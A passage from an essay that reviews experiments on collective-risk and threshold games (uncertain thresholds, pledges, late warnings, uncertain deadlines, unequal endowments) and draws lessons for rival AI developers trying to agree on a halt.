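Schill, Lindahl and Crépin (2015), in *Collective action and the risk of ecosystem regime shifts*, found that risk had no effect on how often groups took too much of a shared resource. Taking too much could make the resource grow back much more slowly, and the probability of this collapse was 10%, 50%, 90% or 100%. When the collapse was likely or certain, however, groups seemed readier to agree on a plan at the start, and those that agreed were more likely to avoid it. Harvesting less may feel different from paying into a fund, so the result doesn't directly contradict the others. It suggests that a high risk helps mainly by giving people a reason to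 make a plan.

### Why some groups do much better at the same risk

A later experiment did not reproduce the best-known result from 2008, that half of the groups fail even at a risk of 90%. *Resource heterogeneity* reports a repeat of that treatment with members of the public at a fair in Barcelona. All 24 groups whose players had equal endowments reached the €120 target. If these groups and the ten from 2008 had the same chance of success, a difference this large would arise about one time in a thousand.

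The Barcelona groups avoided the near misses by staying ahead of €12 a round from the beginning, and they stopped once they had secured the threshold. The groups in 2008 fell behind and tried to catch up. It is not clear why the groups behaved differently. The Barcelona players saw each person's running total as well as the latest payments, which made a shortfall easy to notice, and they won gift cards instead of cash. They may also have been more public-spirited than students, or have felt more watched at a fair than in a laboratory.

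Students can do well too. Luo and colleagues ran the standard game in Bonn, mostly with students, but replaced the 90% chance of losing everything with a certain loss of 90%, which is the same loss on average. Fifteen of 17 groups succeeded, and the lowest total was 116 of the 120 tokens needed. Certainty may have helped, but the experiment had no comparison group that faced the 90% chance instead.

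In another version, players also had a 20% chance of losing all their money whether or not the group reached the threshold. Again, 15 of 17 groups succeeded. We would expect this of risk-neutral players, because the extra danger reduces the value of both paying and not paying by a fifth. Similarly, an AI company that might go bankrupt anyway has no less reason to prevent a catastrophe, provided that bankruptcy would also wipe out whatever it gained by getting ahead of its rivals.

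The stakes in all these games were small. A token in Bonn was worth €0.25, so each player had at most €10 to lose, and participants in the 2018 experiment earned about €20 for a month of daily decisions. The experimenters supplied the money, so the worst outcome was to go home without a prize. Larger stakes could make people more careful, but they would also make contributing more expensive. For AI developers, both the possible loss and what they would give up by holding back are enormous, and we can't learn from experiments with small stakes which would affect their decisions more.

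What happens early in a game can matter as much as the level of risk. *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) reports that five of ten groups succeeded without communication at a risk of 50%, compared with only one of ten in the 2008 experiment. In the 2011 game, the computer made every player pay €2 in each of the first three rounds. Barrett points out that this changed the incentives. Each player had €34 left, so giving nothing more was worth €17 on average, while paying another €14 left a certain €20. The forced payments also set an example of equal sharing.

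Players could not recover their early payments, so only the remaining cost mattered, and the minimum risk at which self-interested players would pay fell from 50% to about 41%. The difference between one success and five is again small enough to be due to chance. But if the effect is real, rivals who have already made sacrifices they cannot recover may find it worth completing a halt at a risk that would have been too low for them to start one.

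## Experiments on whether the threshold is known

In most of the experiments so far, players knew exactly how much their group had to pay to be safe. In 2012, Barrett and Dannenberg used their chip game to test what happens when players don't know this. Their players were 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, in 40 groups of ten. Groups that knew the threshold avoided the catastrophe 18 times out of 20, while groups that knew only that it was between 100 and 200 chips never did.

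As in the model, each player could buy ten cheap chips and ten expensive ones. The loss from buying too few was €15 in some groups and anything from €10 to €20 in others. Before buying, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged a number of chips, and everybody saw both. The players then bought chips once, all at the same time. Afterwards, a volunteer spun a computerized wheel to draw any value the group had not known. The instructions didn't mention the climate.

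| Unknown to the players | Mean chips bought | Lowest and highest group | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150.9 | 136 and 159 | 0% in eight groups, 100% in two |
| Size of the loss | 155.5 | 152 and 161 | 0% in all ten |
| Threshold | 77.2 | 55 and 107 | 93% in one group, 100% in nine |
| Both | 79.9 | 44 and 120 | 80%, 86% and 91% in three groups, 100% in seven |

As the theory predicts, uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation. But this was an easy test, because even the smallest possible loss, €10, was well above the €5.25 at which paying one's share becomes worthwhile. Some AI developers may believe the danger is too small to justify any sacrifice, and the experiment had no players in that position.

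Two of the groups that knew everything failed, both because one player bought far fewer chips than promised and the other nine did not make up the difference.

The groups that didn't know the threshold bought some chips, although the theory predicted that they would buy none. About 30% of their members bought none, but slightly more bought exactly ten, the number available at the low price. Many said they did so because the chips were cheap, or as a compromise between their own interest and the group's. But a group could not have avoided the catastrophe by buying only the cheap chips.

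Students' guesses of the threshold averaged 151 and 153 in the two conditions, close to the true mean of 150, so wishful thinking doesn't explain the failures. Most students said they would take a certain €20 over an even chance of €40, but these more cautious students bought no more chips than the others.

### How narrow the range must be

According to the theory, cooperation should become possible once the range of thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this in 2014 by adding three narrower ranges. They report results for 500 students, including 200 from the earlier experiment.

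| Possible thresholds | Chips needed to be safe | Mean chips bought | Lowest and highest group | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | 150.9 | 136 and 159 | Eight of ten groups safe |
| 145 to 155 | 155 | 153.5 | 148 and 160 | Four groups safe, six with a 30% to 80% chance of escape |
| 140 to 160 | 160 | 117.4 | 80 and 139 | Catastrophe certain in all ten |
| 135 to 165 | 165 | 112.9 | 68 and 130 | Catastrophe certain in all ten |
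| 100 to 200 | 200 | 77.2 | 55 and 107 | Catastrophe certain in nine, 93% likely in one |

Cooperation broke down between widths of 10 and 20, as the theory predicted. The wider range required only five more chips from the whole group, 160 instead of 155, but groups bought 36 fewer. Difficulty in dividing the cost equally can't be the reason, because 160 chips divide evenly into 16 per player, whereas 155 would require some players to buy 15 and others 16.

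Most players also agreed about what to do. When the threshold lay between 140 and 160, 69% of them proposed a total of 160 and 64% pledged 16 chips, but only 33% bought that many.

The break in behaviour was somewhat less sharp than the outcomes suggest. The best group in the 140 to 160 condition bought 139 chips, just below the range, and so had no chance of avoiding the catastrophe. Purchases also kept falling as the range grew wider, whereas the theory predicts none at all beyond the dividing line. Still, the theory deserves some credit for correctly predicting where behaviour would change.

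Narrowing the range of possible thresholds from 100 chips to 20 raised purchases by about 40 chips but didn't help any group avoid catastrophe. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that gradual scientific progress will make cooperation easier. Research into how much restraint AI requires might similarly do little for safety until it is very precise, and it is unclear whether anyone can locate the danger point at all.

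### Why players broke their promises

As the range of possible thresholds widened, the proportion of players who bought at least as many chips as they had pledged fell from 98% to 18%. But the average pledge was 15.8 chips when the threshold lay between 100 and 200, slightly more than the 14.7 chips pledged when it was known.

The last column of the next table shows why. It gives what a player gains, on average, by buying only the ten cheap chips, assuming that the group has pledged just enough to be safe and everyone else keeps their word. Where equal shares are impossible, the figure is for a player with one of the larger shares.

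| Possible thresholds | Kept their pledge | Trusted others "very much" to keep theirs | Pledged mainly to get others to contribute | Gain from breaking the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 98% | 47% | 17% | −€10.25 |
| 145 to 155 | 80% | 47% | 19% | −€3.30 |
| 140 to 160 | 55% | 27% | 33% | €1.20 |
| 135 to 165 | 46% | 29% | 46% | €3.15 |
| 100 to 200 | 18% | 10% | 66% | €8.00 |

When the threshold is known, a player who promises 15 chips and is believed has a strong incentive to buy them, so the others have good reason to believe the promise. Most students said they had used their promises to tell the others their real plans or to build trust. Beyond the dividing line, players can promise for free but lose money if they keep their word. The most profitable course is to promise a lot, hope that this encourages the others, and then buy little.

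Such a promise can influence only people who want to do their part if others do. A purely selfish player would ignore it, because within the range each chip removes the same amount of risk however many the others buy. Proposals also became tactical. Only 29% of players facing the widest range proposed the safe total of 200, and many said they wanted a realistic target or one that would encourage others to contribute.

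The players' trust in other people hardly varied between conditions. In each condition, between 21% and 29% said they trusted others very much, with no clear trend as the range widened. So promises were unreliable because of the incentives, not because some conditions happened to include more dishonest students.

Players' reactions to a shortfall in pledges also depended on how precisely they knew the threshold. When they knew it was 150, they bought more than they had promised. When they knew only that it lay between 145 and 155, some bought more and others bought less. With wider ranges, there was no clear pattern.

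Players felt most betrayed just beyond the dividing line, where 30% felt very much betrayed, compared with 16% in the widest range. Presumably players there had expected little from one another. For AI developers, this suggests that a rival's promise to hold back is informative only if the rival would still want to keep it once others believed it.

### An uncertain threshold compared with none

In *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested whether a catastrophe with an unknown threshold affects behaviour at all. They had another 100 students play the chip game without any catastrophe, which makes it an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

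These groups bought 49 chips on average, compared with 77 when the threshold for catastrophe was somewhere between 100 and 200. Self-interested players would have bought nothing in either game. Groups facing a catastrophe probably bought more because they had more to lose. Each of their players was €14 better off if everyone cooperated fully than if nobody bought anything, compared with only €4 in the game without a catastrophe.

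The extra 28 chips were worth €1.40 to each player, before counting their cost, but did almost nothing to prevent the catastrophe. Only a quarter of the players used any expensive chips, and only two out of 100 used all of theirs. Only 18% of players kept their pledges when there was a catastrophe, compared with 33% when there wasn't, partly because they had pledged about five more chips.

If AI developers behave similarly, a vague warning of disaster may persuade them to take precautions they would otherwise neglect, provided those precautions require little sacrifice. Such precautions would be worthwhile in themselves, but they would not be a sign that the developers will later accept a halt that requires a large sacrifice.

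### A conflicting result

Not every experiment finds that uncertainty is so damaging. In *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) ran a close copy of the chip game with students in Vienna. When the threshold was 150, six of ten groups reached it. Groups' average chance of success was 50% when the threshold lay between 100 and 200, and 74% when it lay between 140 and 160. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

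The result for the narrower range fits the theory better once the price of tokens is taken into account. The expensive tokens in Vienna cost €0.50 instead of €1, which raises the dividing line from about 16 tokens to about 33. A range of 20 was therefore narrow enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium.

With the wide range, a quarter of the players bought all 20 of their tokens, including the expensive ones, even though each of those cost €0.50 and was worth only €0.20 to its buyer. The temptation to buy only the cheap tokens was weaker than in the original Magdeburg game. If everyone had pledged 20, a player who then bought only the cheap tokens would have gained €3, compared with €8 in Magdeburg.

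Experience may also matter. The Magdeburg students first played five practice rounds with changing partners, in which they could see how others behaved. The Vienna students, who mostly kept their promises, had no practice rounds. Carlsson and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation but are unsure why practice would make such a difference. In Magdeburg, purchases in the practice rounds did not predict purchases in the real one, which is slight evidence against this explanation, though all the players may have learned the same lesson.

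These results suggest that an uncertain threshold does not always destroy cooperation. It seems more likely to do so when restraint is expensive and people have already seen one another break promises. Leading AI developers are probably closer to the Magdeburg students in both respects, because they would lose a great deal by halting and have watched one another for years.

The Vienna students also played a weakest-link version, in which every player had to reach the threshold individually. When the threshold was 15 tokens each, nine of ten groups succeeded. When it could be anywhere between 10 and 20, the average chance of success fell to 15%, and even a range of 14 to 16 reduced it to 46%.

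In theory, uncertainty should do less harm in this version, because each player's purchase can decide the outcome. If everyone else buys 20 tokens, a player who buys 19 saves €0.50 but raises the chance of losing €15 by about nine percentage points. It is therefore in each player's interest to keep a promise of 20 if the others keep theirs.

Only 5% of players bought nothing in the wide range, but if each of ten members has a 5% chance of buying nothing, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. Four of the ten groups had no chance of success because somebody bought too little. If halting AI is a weakest-link problem, these figures are more relevant than those for the ordinary game. With four developers, each with the same 5% chance of defecting, the chance of failure would be 19%.

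### When even the odds are unknown

The students who faced an uncertain threshold in these experiments knew that every value in the range was equally likely. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014), in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, also tested groups that did not know the odds of each value. Their 180 students played the standard game with two changes: every player in a group that missed the threshold lost 90% of their remaining money for certain, and players could propose a group total before the first and sixth rounds.

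Some groups knew that the threshold was €120. For others, it could be any multiple of €20 from zero to €240, and after the game a participant drew it from a bag of 52 balls. In one condition, the bag held four balls for each value. In the other, a student in a separate room had decided how many balls each value would get without knowing what the balls were for, and neither the players nor the experimenters knew the odds during the game.

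| Threshold | Mean total paid | Lowest and highest group | Groups that paid at least €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €120 | €121.2 | €120 and €126 | 10 of 10 |
| Uncertain, with known odds | €101.4 | €58 and €122 | 2 of 10 |
| Uncertain, with unknown odds | €83.0 | €26 and €118 | 0 of 10 |

The groups that knew the odds did better than the table suggests. Their best total was €100, even though it gave only a 46% chance of success, because paying more would have left too little money to protect. On average they paid almost exactly €100, although self-interested players would have stopped at €40 or less. But the groups varied widely, and some paid far too little.

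Groups paid about €18 less when they did not know the odds. That condition is the most like AI, where no one can reliably say how likely a given amount of restraint is to be enough. But the totals varied so much that a difference this large between two sets of ten groups would arise by chance about one time in eight, so the evidence that unknown odds do additional harm is suggestive at best.

When the odds were unknown, first-round payments predicted well what groups later paid, but first proposals had little connection with it. The average first proposal was between €121 and €125 in all three conditions. The group that paid least overall paid €6 in the first round and €26 in total, while the group that paid most paid €14 and €118.

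This might mean that generous people give a lot both early and late. But 40% of the players who did not know the odds said they had paid less than planned because others paid little, compared with 3% of those who knew the threshold, so a poor start apparently discouraged people. A developer that wants rivals to believe in its restraint would do better to give up something valuable early than to announce an ambitious target.

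### Why these groups did better than those of 2008

In the 2008 experiment, half of the groups failed even though they knew the threshold and faced a 90% risk. The Magdeburg groups that knew the threshold almost always succeeded, even with ten members instead of six. Several features of the game could explain the difference.

The most obvious difference is communication, which the 2008 players did not have. Barrett and Dannenberg give this as the reason, and the Vienna experiment supports their explanation. Its students played once without pledges and once with them, and received no feedback in between. With a known threshold, pledges raised the success rate from 30% to 60% in the ordinary game and from 30% to 90% in the weakest-link game.

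Pledges also let players notice a shortfall before anyone had spent money. In the chip game with a known threshold and a known loss, groups pledged about 147 chips on average but then bought 151. A third of the players said they chose their purchase to be safe or to make up for what others might fail to buy.

The chip game also required only one decision, so nobody could wait to see what the others would do, and there was no final round in which everyone hoped that somebody else would pay the remainder. But having only one decision can't have been essential to success, because all ten groups that knew the threshold in the experiment by Dannenberg and colleagues succeeded over ten rounds.

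Cheap contributions may have helped too. By spending €1 each, the players could bring their group to 100 chips, two thirds of the way to the threshold, but the remaining chips were expensive. A player choosing between a full share and nothing needed to believe there was at least a 35% chance that the others would do their part. By this measure, the chip game was harder than the 2008 game at a 90% risk. The equivalent figure there was only 11%, because a player whose group failed would probably have lost the money anyway.

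Players in Magdeburg always lost money if they missed the threshold, whereas the players in 2008 had a 10% chance of avoiding the loss. The groups in Bonn that faced a guaranteed loss also did well. Communication is the best-supported explanation, but the certainty of the loss may have contributed.

Rival AI developers and governments can talk to each other, so in this respect the later experiments are a better guide to their behaviour. If they knew how much restraint was enough and had a strong interest in achieving it, simply telling each other their intentions might make them much more likely to succeed.

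### Paying to learn the threshold

If uncertainty about the threshold does so much harm, rivals have a reason to reduce it. Hurlstone, White and Newell study warnings about a moving threshold in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*. In *You Know, So I Know!*, Stangenberg and Xu (2025) instead let players buy information before they decided, in a two-player game. Each player had 10 units of money and could contribute 0, 5 or 10. The pair shared a bonus of 30 if their contributions reached a threshold that was equally likely to be 10 or 20.

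Without further information, pairs succeeded 27% of the time. When each player could privately buy a hint that was right 90% of the time, the success rate rose to 39%. When each player could also see whether the other had bought a hint, but not the hint itself, the success rate rose to 50%.

Players did not buy significantly more hints when the other player could see the purchase. But they did treat the purchase as a sign of the other player's intentions, contributing more if the other had bought a hint and less if not. Pairs in which both players bought a hint succeeded 69% of the time when purchases were visible and 54% when they were private. Rivals who can't share their safety research might therefore still benefit from showing one another that they are doing it.

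The incentive to buy information is weaker in larger groups. Fernández Domingos and colleagues prove that, in their evolutionary model, learning the threshold is never worth more to a player than the cost of contributing. An uninformed player could always contribute, so information helps only by revealing when the contribution would be wasted, and it can save the player no more than that contribution.

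The case for public funding of research into the threshold is strong, because a company would value that research according to what it might save by avoiding unnecessary restraint, even if the research could help prevent a disaster for everyone.

The players in the model also use the information badly. They contribute according to whether the threshold is above or below a fixed level, without considering whether their own contribution is likely to decide the outcome. As a result, they earn less than they could have without any information, even before paying for it. The groups still benefit because several informed players often contribute together, and their combined contributions can decide the outcome.

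When players in a network can pass information to their neighbours, fewer of them buy it, but groups succeed more often. Random errors in the shared information do little harm. False information is much more damaging, particularly when it comes from sources that always report that no contributions are needed. These sources do up to three times as much harm in the best-connected positions as in random ones. Players who buy accurate information limit the damage by sharing it.

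An AI developer that wants to continue its work has an obvious motive to claim that little restraint is needed, and the largest developers are in a good position to be heard. In the model, cooperation recovers after the sources of false information disappear, but the recovery can take a few thousand generations of players copying one another.

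## Experiments on late warnings and uncertain deadlines

In most threshold experiments, players get all their information before they make their first payment, whereas AI developers are likely to learn as they go. A safety test or an accident might show, after years of planning, that the danger is closer than they had assumed. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), Hurlstone, White and Newell tested whether information that arrives halfway through the game can still help.

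Their 240 players, from the University of Western Australia, formed 40 groups of six. They played the ten-round game of Dannenberg and colleagues, starting with $40 each. If a group missed the threshold, its players lost 90% of their remaining money. Players made proposals and pledges before rounds one and six. Ten groups knew throughout that the threshold was $120. The other 30 knew at first only that it lay between $0 and $240. Just before round six, ten of these 30 received a surprise message that narrowed the range by 70%, and another ten received one that narrowed it by 90%.

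| What players knew about the threshold | Mean total paid | Groups that paid at least $120 | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119.0 | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101.4 | 3 of 10 | 42% |
| $84 to $156 from round six | $109.4 | 4 of 10 | 38% |
| $108 to $132 from round six | $124.2 | 7 of 10 | 61% |

Cutting the range of possible thresholds by 70% made no clear difference. Groups paid $8 more on average, which could easily be chance, and they were no safer. A total of $102 gives a 42% chance of success when the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240, but only a 25% chance when it lies between $84 and $156. Groups therefore had to pay more after the warning to keep the same odds.

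The 90% cut visibly increased payments, which jumped in round six and were well above those of unwarned groups over the second half of the game. The number of groups that reached $120 rose from three of ten to seven of ten, but with so few groups, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in six. Measured by each group's actual odds, the success rate rose from 42% to 61%, which could also be chance. The experiment is good evidence that a precise warning makes people pay more, but weaker evidence that it helps them avert the catastrophe.

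Only two of the ten groups that received the precise warning paid the $132 needed to be completely safe, although this was just $22 per player. Self-interest explains this quite well. Once a group has paid about $124, another $2 reduces the risk by eight percentage points. That reduction is worth about $2 to the player who pays for it, but six times as much to the whole group. In Hurlstone and colleagues' model, a group of self-interested players stops at $124.71, which is almost exactly the average these groups paid.

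### A threshold that is closer than expected

The warnings in that experiment narrowed the range around $120, which was already its midpoint. It would be worse to learn that the threshold is also much higher than expected, because the group would then have to do more in the time left. Hurlstone and colleagues tested this situation in 2026 with 750 online participants from the UK, in 150 groups of five.

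Each player had 40 tokens, worth £0.50 each, and the other rules were the same. A group of five could therefore pay at most 20 tokens a round, or 200 in the whole game. The six conditions had 25 groups each. In two of them, the threshold was initially between 50 and 150, but changed to a narrow range around 150 just before round six.

| What players knew about the threshold | Median total paid | Groups that paid at least 100 | Groups that paid at least 150 |
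|---|---|---|---|
| 100 throughout | 108 | 25 of 25 | Not reported |
| 50 to 150 throughout | 114 | 20 of 25 | Not reported |
| 150 throughout | 152 | Nearly all | 16 of 25 (64%) |
| 100 to 200 throughout | 142 | Nearly all | 7 of 25 (28%) |
| 50 to 150, then 135 to 165 | 140 | 24 of 25 | 7 of 25 (28%) |
| 50 to 150, then 145 to 155 | 148 | 25 of 25 | 9 of 25 (36%) |

The paper reports that 90% of groups reached 100 tokens after the less precise warning, but no whole number of the 25 groups gives 90%. Its statistical test is consistent with 24 groups, or 96%, and the table uses that figure.

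Both warnings raised contributions sharply. Groups that had been aiming for about 100 tokens ended up contributing as much as groups that had faced the range from 100 to 200 from the start. But the success rate at the 150-token mark was only 28% after the less precise warning, the same as under lasting uncertainty. It was 36% after the more precise warning, a difference well within the range of chance.

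A total of 150 tokens guaranteed safety only when the threshold was known to be 150. In the other three conditions, it gave about an even chance. The median group totals in Hurlstone and colleagues' supplement correspond to a 43% chance of escaping the loss when the range stayed at 100 to 200, 19% after the less precise warning and 36% after the more precise one. Warned groups contributed far more than they had planned to, but most still failed to escape the loss.

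The warnings did help more groups reach 100 tokens. Of the 50 warned groups, 49 contributed at least that much, compared with 20 of the 25 groups that still faced a threshold between 50 and 150. Those contributions would have been enough if the alarm had been false and the true threshold had been 100. An exaggerated warning about AI might similarly prevent a milder danger, though developers would give up more than they needed to.

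When the average threshold was 100 tokens, groups that knew only that the threshold lay between 50 and 150 contributed slightly more than groups that knew it exactly, which conflicts with most earlier experiments. Hurlstone and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that their range was narrower than in comparable games. In their model, players who wanted the best result for the whole group would contribute about 119 tokens, more than the average threshold. For the Australian game, where the range ran from $0 to $240, the same calculation gives about $107, less than the average threshold.

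Yet the median group that was uncertain about the threshold had about a 36% chance of missing it, while every group that knew the threshold reached it. So AI developers who don't know how much safety work is enough could work just as hard as if they did, and still be more likely to fail.

### Why a late warning may not be enough

Hurlstone and colleagues' model predicts that a group facing a threshold between 50 and 150 will pay about 60 tokens in the first five rounds if its members pursue their joint interest. The warned groups' payments were consistent with this. But five players can pay at most 100 tokens in the last five rounds. A group that has paid 60 needs 90 more to reach 150, and 95 more to be sure of meeting a threshold between 145 and 155. It cannot meet a threshold of 165, which would take 105 more.

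The shortage of time also means that a group can no longer succeed with a free rider. At the start of the game, a group can reach 150 tokens even if one member contributes nothing, because the other four have 160 between them. If the group has contributed only 60 tokens after five rounds, it needs something from every member. One player who contributes two tokens a round instead of four uses up all the slack, and a player who contributes less than two makes the group fail. A late warning can therefore turn a game in which players can make up for one another into something close to a weakest-link problem.

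The Australian groups had more room to catch up after the warning. A group that had paid $60 by then needed another $72 to be completely safe, and could have paid up to $120 more. This may be one reason the precise warning seemed more effective there.

Lateness can't be the whole explanation, because nine of the 25 groups that knew from the start that the threshold was 150 also failed. Reaching 150 costs each player 30 tokens, three quarters of the endowment, so it requires more trust. Suppose each player pays either the fair share or nothing. When the threshold is 100, a player who pays 20 tokens finishes with 20 if the others pay too and with two if they don't, while a player who pays nothing finishes with four. Paying is the better choice if the chance that the others will pay is above 11%. When the threshold is 150, a player who pays the fair share finishes with ten tokens if the others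 pay and one if they don't, so the chance that they will pay must be above 33%.

The effect of lateness is hard to separate from the effect of the remaining uncertainty. Of the groups that always knew the threshold was 150, 64% succeeded, compared with 36% of those that learned halfway through that it was between 145 and 155. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in eleven. The best comparison would have been with groups that knew the 145 to 155 range from the start, but there were none. In the earlier chip game, every group that knew such a range in advance had at least some chance of avoiding the catastrophe.

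Groups also planned part of the shortfall. After the warnings, their proposals and pledges rose markedly but typically stayed below 150. Hurlstone and colleagues found that these later announcements predicted what groups paid in total, whereas those made before the first round did not. They suggest that countries should submit new climate commitments whenever a precise warning arrives. It would be sensible for AI developers to do the same, although the later pledges had an advantage as predictors because, by round six, players had already seen one another's payments for half of the game.

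Another remedy is to set a target for the middle of the game. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Milinski and colleagues that tried this. Payments peaked at the halfway point, fell sharply and then recovered. Groups became modestly more likely to reach the final threshold. An early target would also leave less to do if bad news came later.

How far this applies to AI depends on the kind of halt. A company can switch off a running system quickly, provided it still controls the system, so a late warning may leave enough time. Halting development takes longer because rivals must agree on terms and find ways to verify compliance. They also can't easily take back a dangerous capability that has already spread. In addition, the players all received the same warning from experimenters they had no reason to doubt, whereas rival AI firms may doubt one another's warnings.

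### When nobody knows the deadline

All these players knew that the game would end after round ten, but AI developers don't know how long they have. In *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization*, Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020) studied uncertain deadlines with 246 people in Brussels, mostly students. The participants played the standard game at a 90% risk, without communication or any mention of the climate.

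Twelve groups played exactly ten rounds. For another 14 groups, the game had a one in three chance of ending after round eight and each later round. For the remaining 15, it had a one in five chance of ending after round six and each later round. The average length was ten rounds in every condition, and the players knew this.

| When the game could end | Groups that reached the threshold | When successful groups reached it, on average | Members of successful groups who paid exactly their fair share |
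|---|---|---|---|
| Only after round ten | 8 of 12 | Round ten | 44% |
| From round eight | 9 of 14 | Round eight | 31% |
| From round six | 7 of 15 | Round eight | 19% |

People paid earlier when they didn't know the deadline. If the game could end as early as round eight, they paid almost as though it had only eight rounds, and they succeeded about as often as groups with a fixed deadline. If it could end as early as round six, groups had to average 20 of a possible 24 units a round to be sure of reaching the target in time. These groups paid more than the others in the early rounds, but less than 20 units a round.

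A group that planned to finish in round eight had only a 64% chance that the game would last that long. The players were also unlucky, since eight of the 15 games ended before round eight and we would expect about five to do so. The differences in success could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that an uncertain deadline makes groups fail.

An uncertain deadline seems less harmful than a very uncertain threshold. A plausible reason is that players who don't know the deadline still know how much they must pay, so they can tell when they are close and when they are safe. They can also protect themselves against a short game by paying early. When the threshold could lie anywhere in a wide range, the group can't be sure it is safe until it has paid enough to meet the highest possible threshold. AI developers know neither the threshold nor the deadline, and the experiment did not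 test both kinds of uncertainty together.

Contributions also became less equal. In successful groups, the proportion of players who paid exactly their fair share fell from 44% with a fixed deadline to 19% with the most uncertain one. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that cautious players planned for a short game and bolder ones for a long game. If AI developers disagree about how soon the danger will arrive, those who expect it soonest may similarly make most of the sacrifices.

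When the deadline was uncertain, members of successful groups tended to contribute more after the others had been generous in the previous round, and less after the others had given little. This pattern was weak or absent in the groups that failed. Fernández Domingos and colleagues conclude that reciprocity seems important for success. They may be right, but they sorted the groups by outcome after the game, so the comparison can't establish this. Reciprocity can also make a bad start worse, because players copy selfishness as well as generosity.

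### Why players wait

Dividing a sacrifice into steps should make cooperation easier. *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Hilbe, Abou Chakra and colleagues, 2013) begins with an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two parties each promise to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Each may be tempted to cheat if they must pay all at once, but if they pay in small instalments, each can test the other while risking little money and stop if the other stops.

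Hilbe and colleagues simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. When the risk of disaster was above 50%, more rounds made groups more likely to reach the threshold. The extra rounds were especially useful at moderate risks and in larger groups, which otherwise found it harder to coordinate. But players learned to pay late. In a two-player game with two rounds, when disaster was nearly certain to follow failure, they were about twice as likely to pay in the second round as in the first.

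Waiting protects a player from exploitation. In the standard game, someone who has paid nothing after five rounds can pay at most €20 in the remaining five, which is the fair share. The other players can no longer expect this person to cover their shortfalls. Someone who paid €10 early can still pay another €20, and may end up covering for a free rider.

Early payments still matter in the simulations, because they persuade players who cooperate conditionally to join in. Once cooperation is common, individuals gain by delaying, and delaying is also each player's best protection against the others. But if everyone in a group waits until round six, they must pay the maximum in every remaining round to reach a threshold of €120. If they learned at that point that the threshold was €130, they could no longer reach it.

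Hilbe and colleagues compared their simulated results with the 2008 experiment at a 90% risk and found that the students also delayed, but by less than the model predicted. They suggest that people who played repeatedly might learn to wait longer. If so, experiments with first-time players may underestimate how long experienced rivals would wait.

Abou Chakra, Bumann and colleagues (2018), in *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change*, simulated games of up to four rounds in which a loss could strike in the first round, the last round, a random round or every round. Waiting succeeded only when players knew when the loss would strike and could remove the risk by paying enough. In the other cases, acting early was better.

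Suppose two players with €40 each can remove a 90% risk of losing everything by paying €20 each. If the danger comes in round four, each keeps €20 whether they pay in round one or round four. If it is equally likely to come in any of the four rounds, paying in round one still leaves each player with €20, but waiting until round four leaves about €8 on average, because three times out of four the danger arrives before they have paid.

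Abou Chakra and colleagues also found that players contributed early when they could suffer a loss in every round, even if they could not lose everything at once. In that case, early contributions reduced the risk in all later rounds. A series of limited AI accidents might therefore give developers a better reason to act early than a single distant catastrophe would, as long as the accidents hurt the developers themselves and restraint made the next one less likely.

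The Brussels students, who played only once, moved in the direction this model predicts but didn't pay fast enough to be safe. According to Fernández Domingos and colleagues, the students hesitated to pay even more in the first rounds when they couldn't be sure the others would do the same.

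## Experiments on unequal groups and on communication

Most of the players described so far started with equal amounts of money, so they had an obvious way to divide the cost. AI developers differ greatly in wealth and progress, and they may agree that somebody must hold back but disagree about who. They can also talk to one another. Tavoni and colleagues varied both inequality and communication in their 2011 experiment with three forced opening rounds. Unequal groups succeeded less often, and groups that could make pledges succeeded more often, but each condition had only ten groups, and either difference could be due to chance.

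The players were 240 students in Magdeburg, in groups of six that faced a 50% risk. Payments in the first three rounds were forced. In the equal groups, everyone had to pay €2 a round. In the unequal groups, three players had to pay €4 a round and the other three paid nothing, which left three poor players with €28 each and three rich players with €40 each. Every group therefore entered round four with €36 in the fund and €84 still to find. Half of the groups could announce their planned payments before round four and again before round eight.

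| Condition | Groups that reached €120 | Mean total paid by groups that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, no pledges | 5 of 10 | €70.0 |
| Unequal, no pledges | 2 of 10 | €95.5 |
| Equal, with pledges | 7 of 10 | €62.7 |
| Unequal, with pledges | 6 of 10 | €88.0 |

If inequality made no difference, a gap as large as five successes versus two would arise about one time in three. Unequal groups succeeded six times with pledges and twice without, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in six. Counting equal and unequal groups together, 13 of 20 succeeded with pledges and 7 of 20 without, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in nine. Tavoni and colleagues write that communication increased success "dramatically", but these numbers don't support so strong a claim. The effect is more believable because pledges also raised success rates in the later experiment in Vienna.

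The last column shows that equal and unequal groups failed in different ways. Six of the eight equal groups that failed paid €70 or less, so they had mostly given up early and left the outcome to the lottery. Only two of the 12 unequal groups that failed paid that little. The others kept paying and still fell short, which left their members worse off. Inequality apparently left these students no less willing to pay, but made it harder for them to agree on who should.

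### Two ideas of a fair share

According to theory, the unequal groups could afford the threshold as easily as the equal ones. At a risk of 50%, self-interested players will contribute up to half of what they have left, which is €17 for each player in an equal group, and €20 for a rich player and €14 for a poor one in an unequal group. Either kind of group could therefore raise up to €102, and it needed only €84.

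But there were two natural ways to divide the €84. If the forced payments don't count, all six players should pay another €14. If they do count, everyone should pay €20 over the whole game, so the rich should pay the full €20 and the poor another €8.

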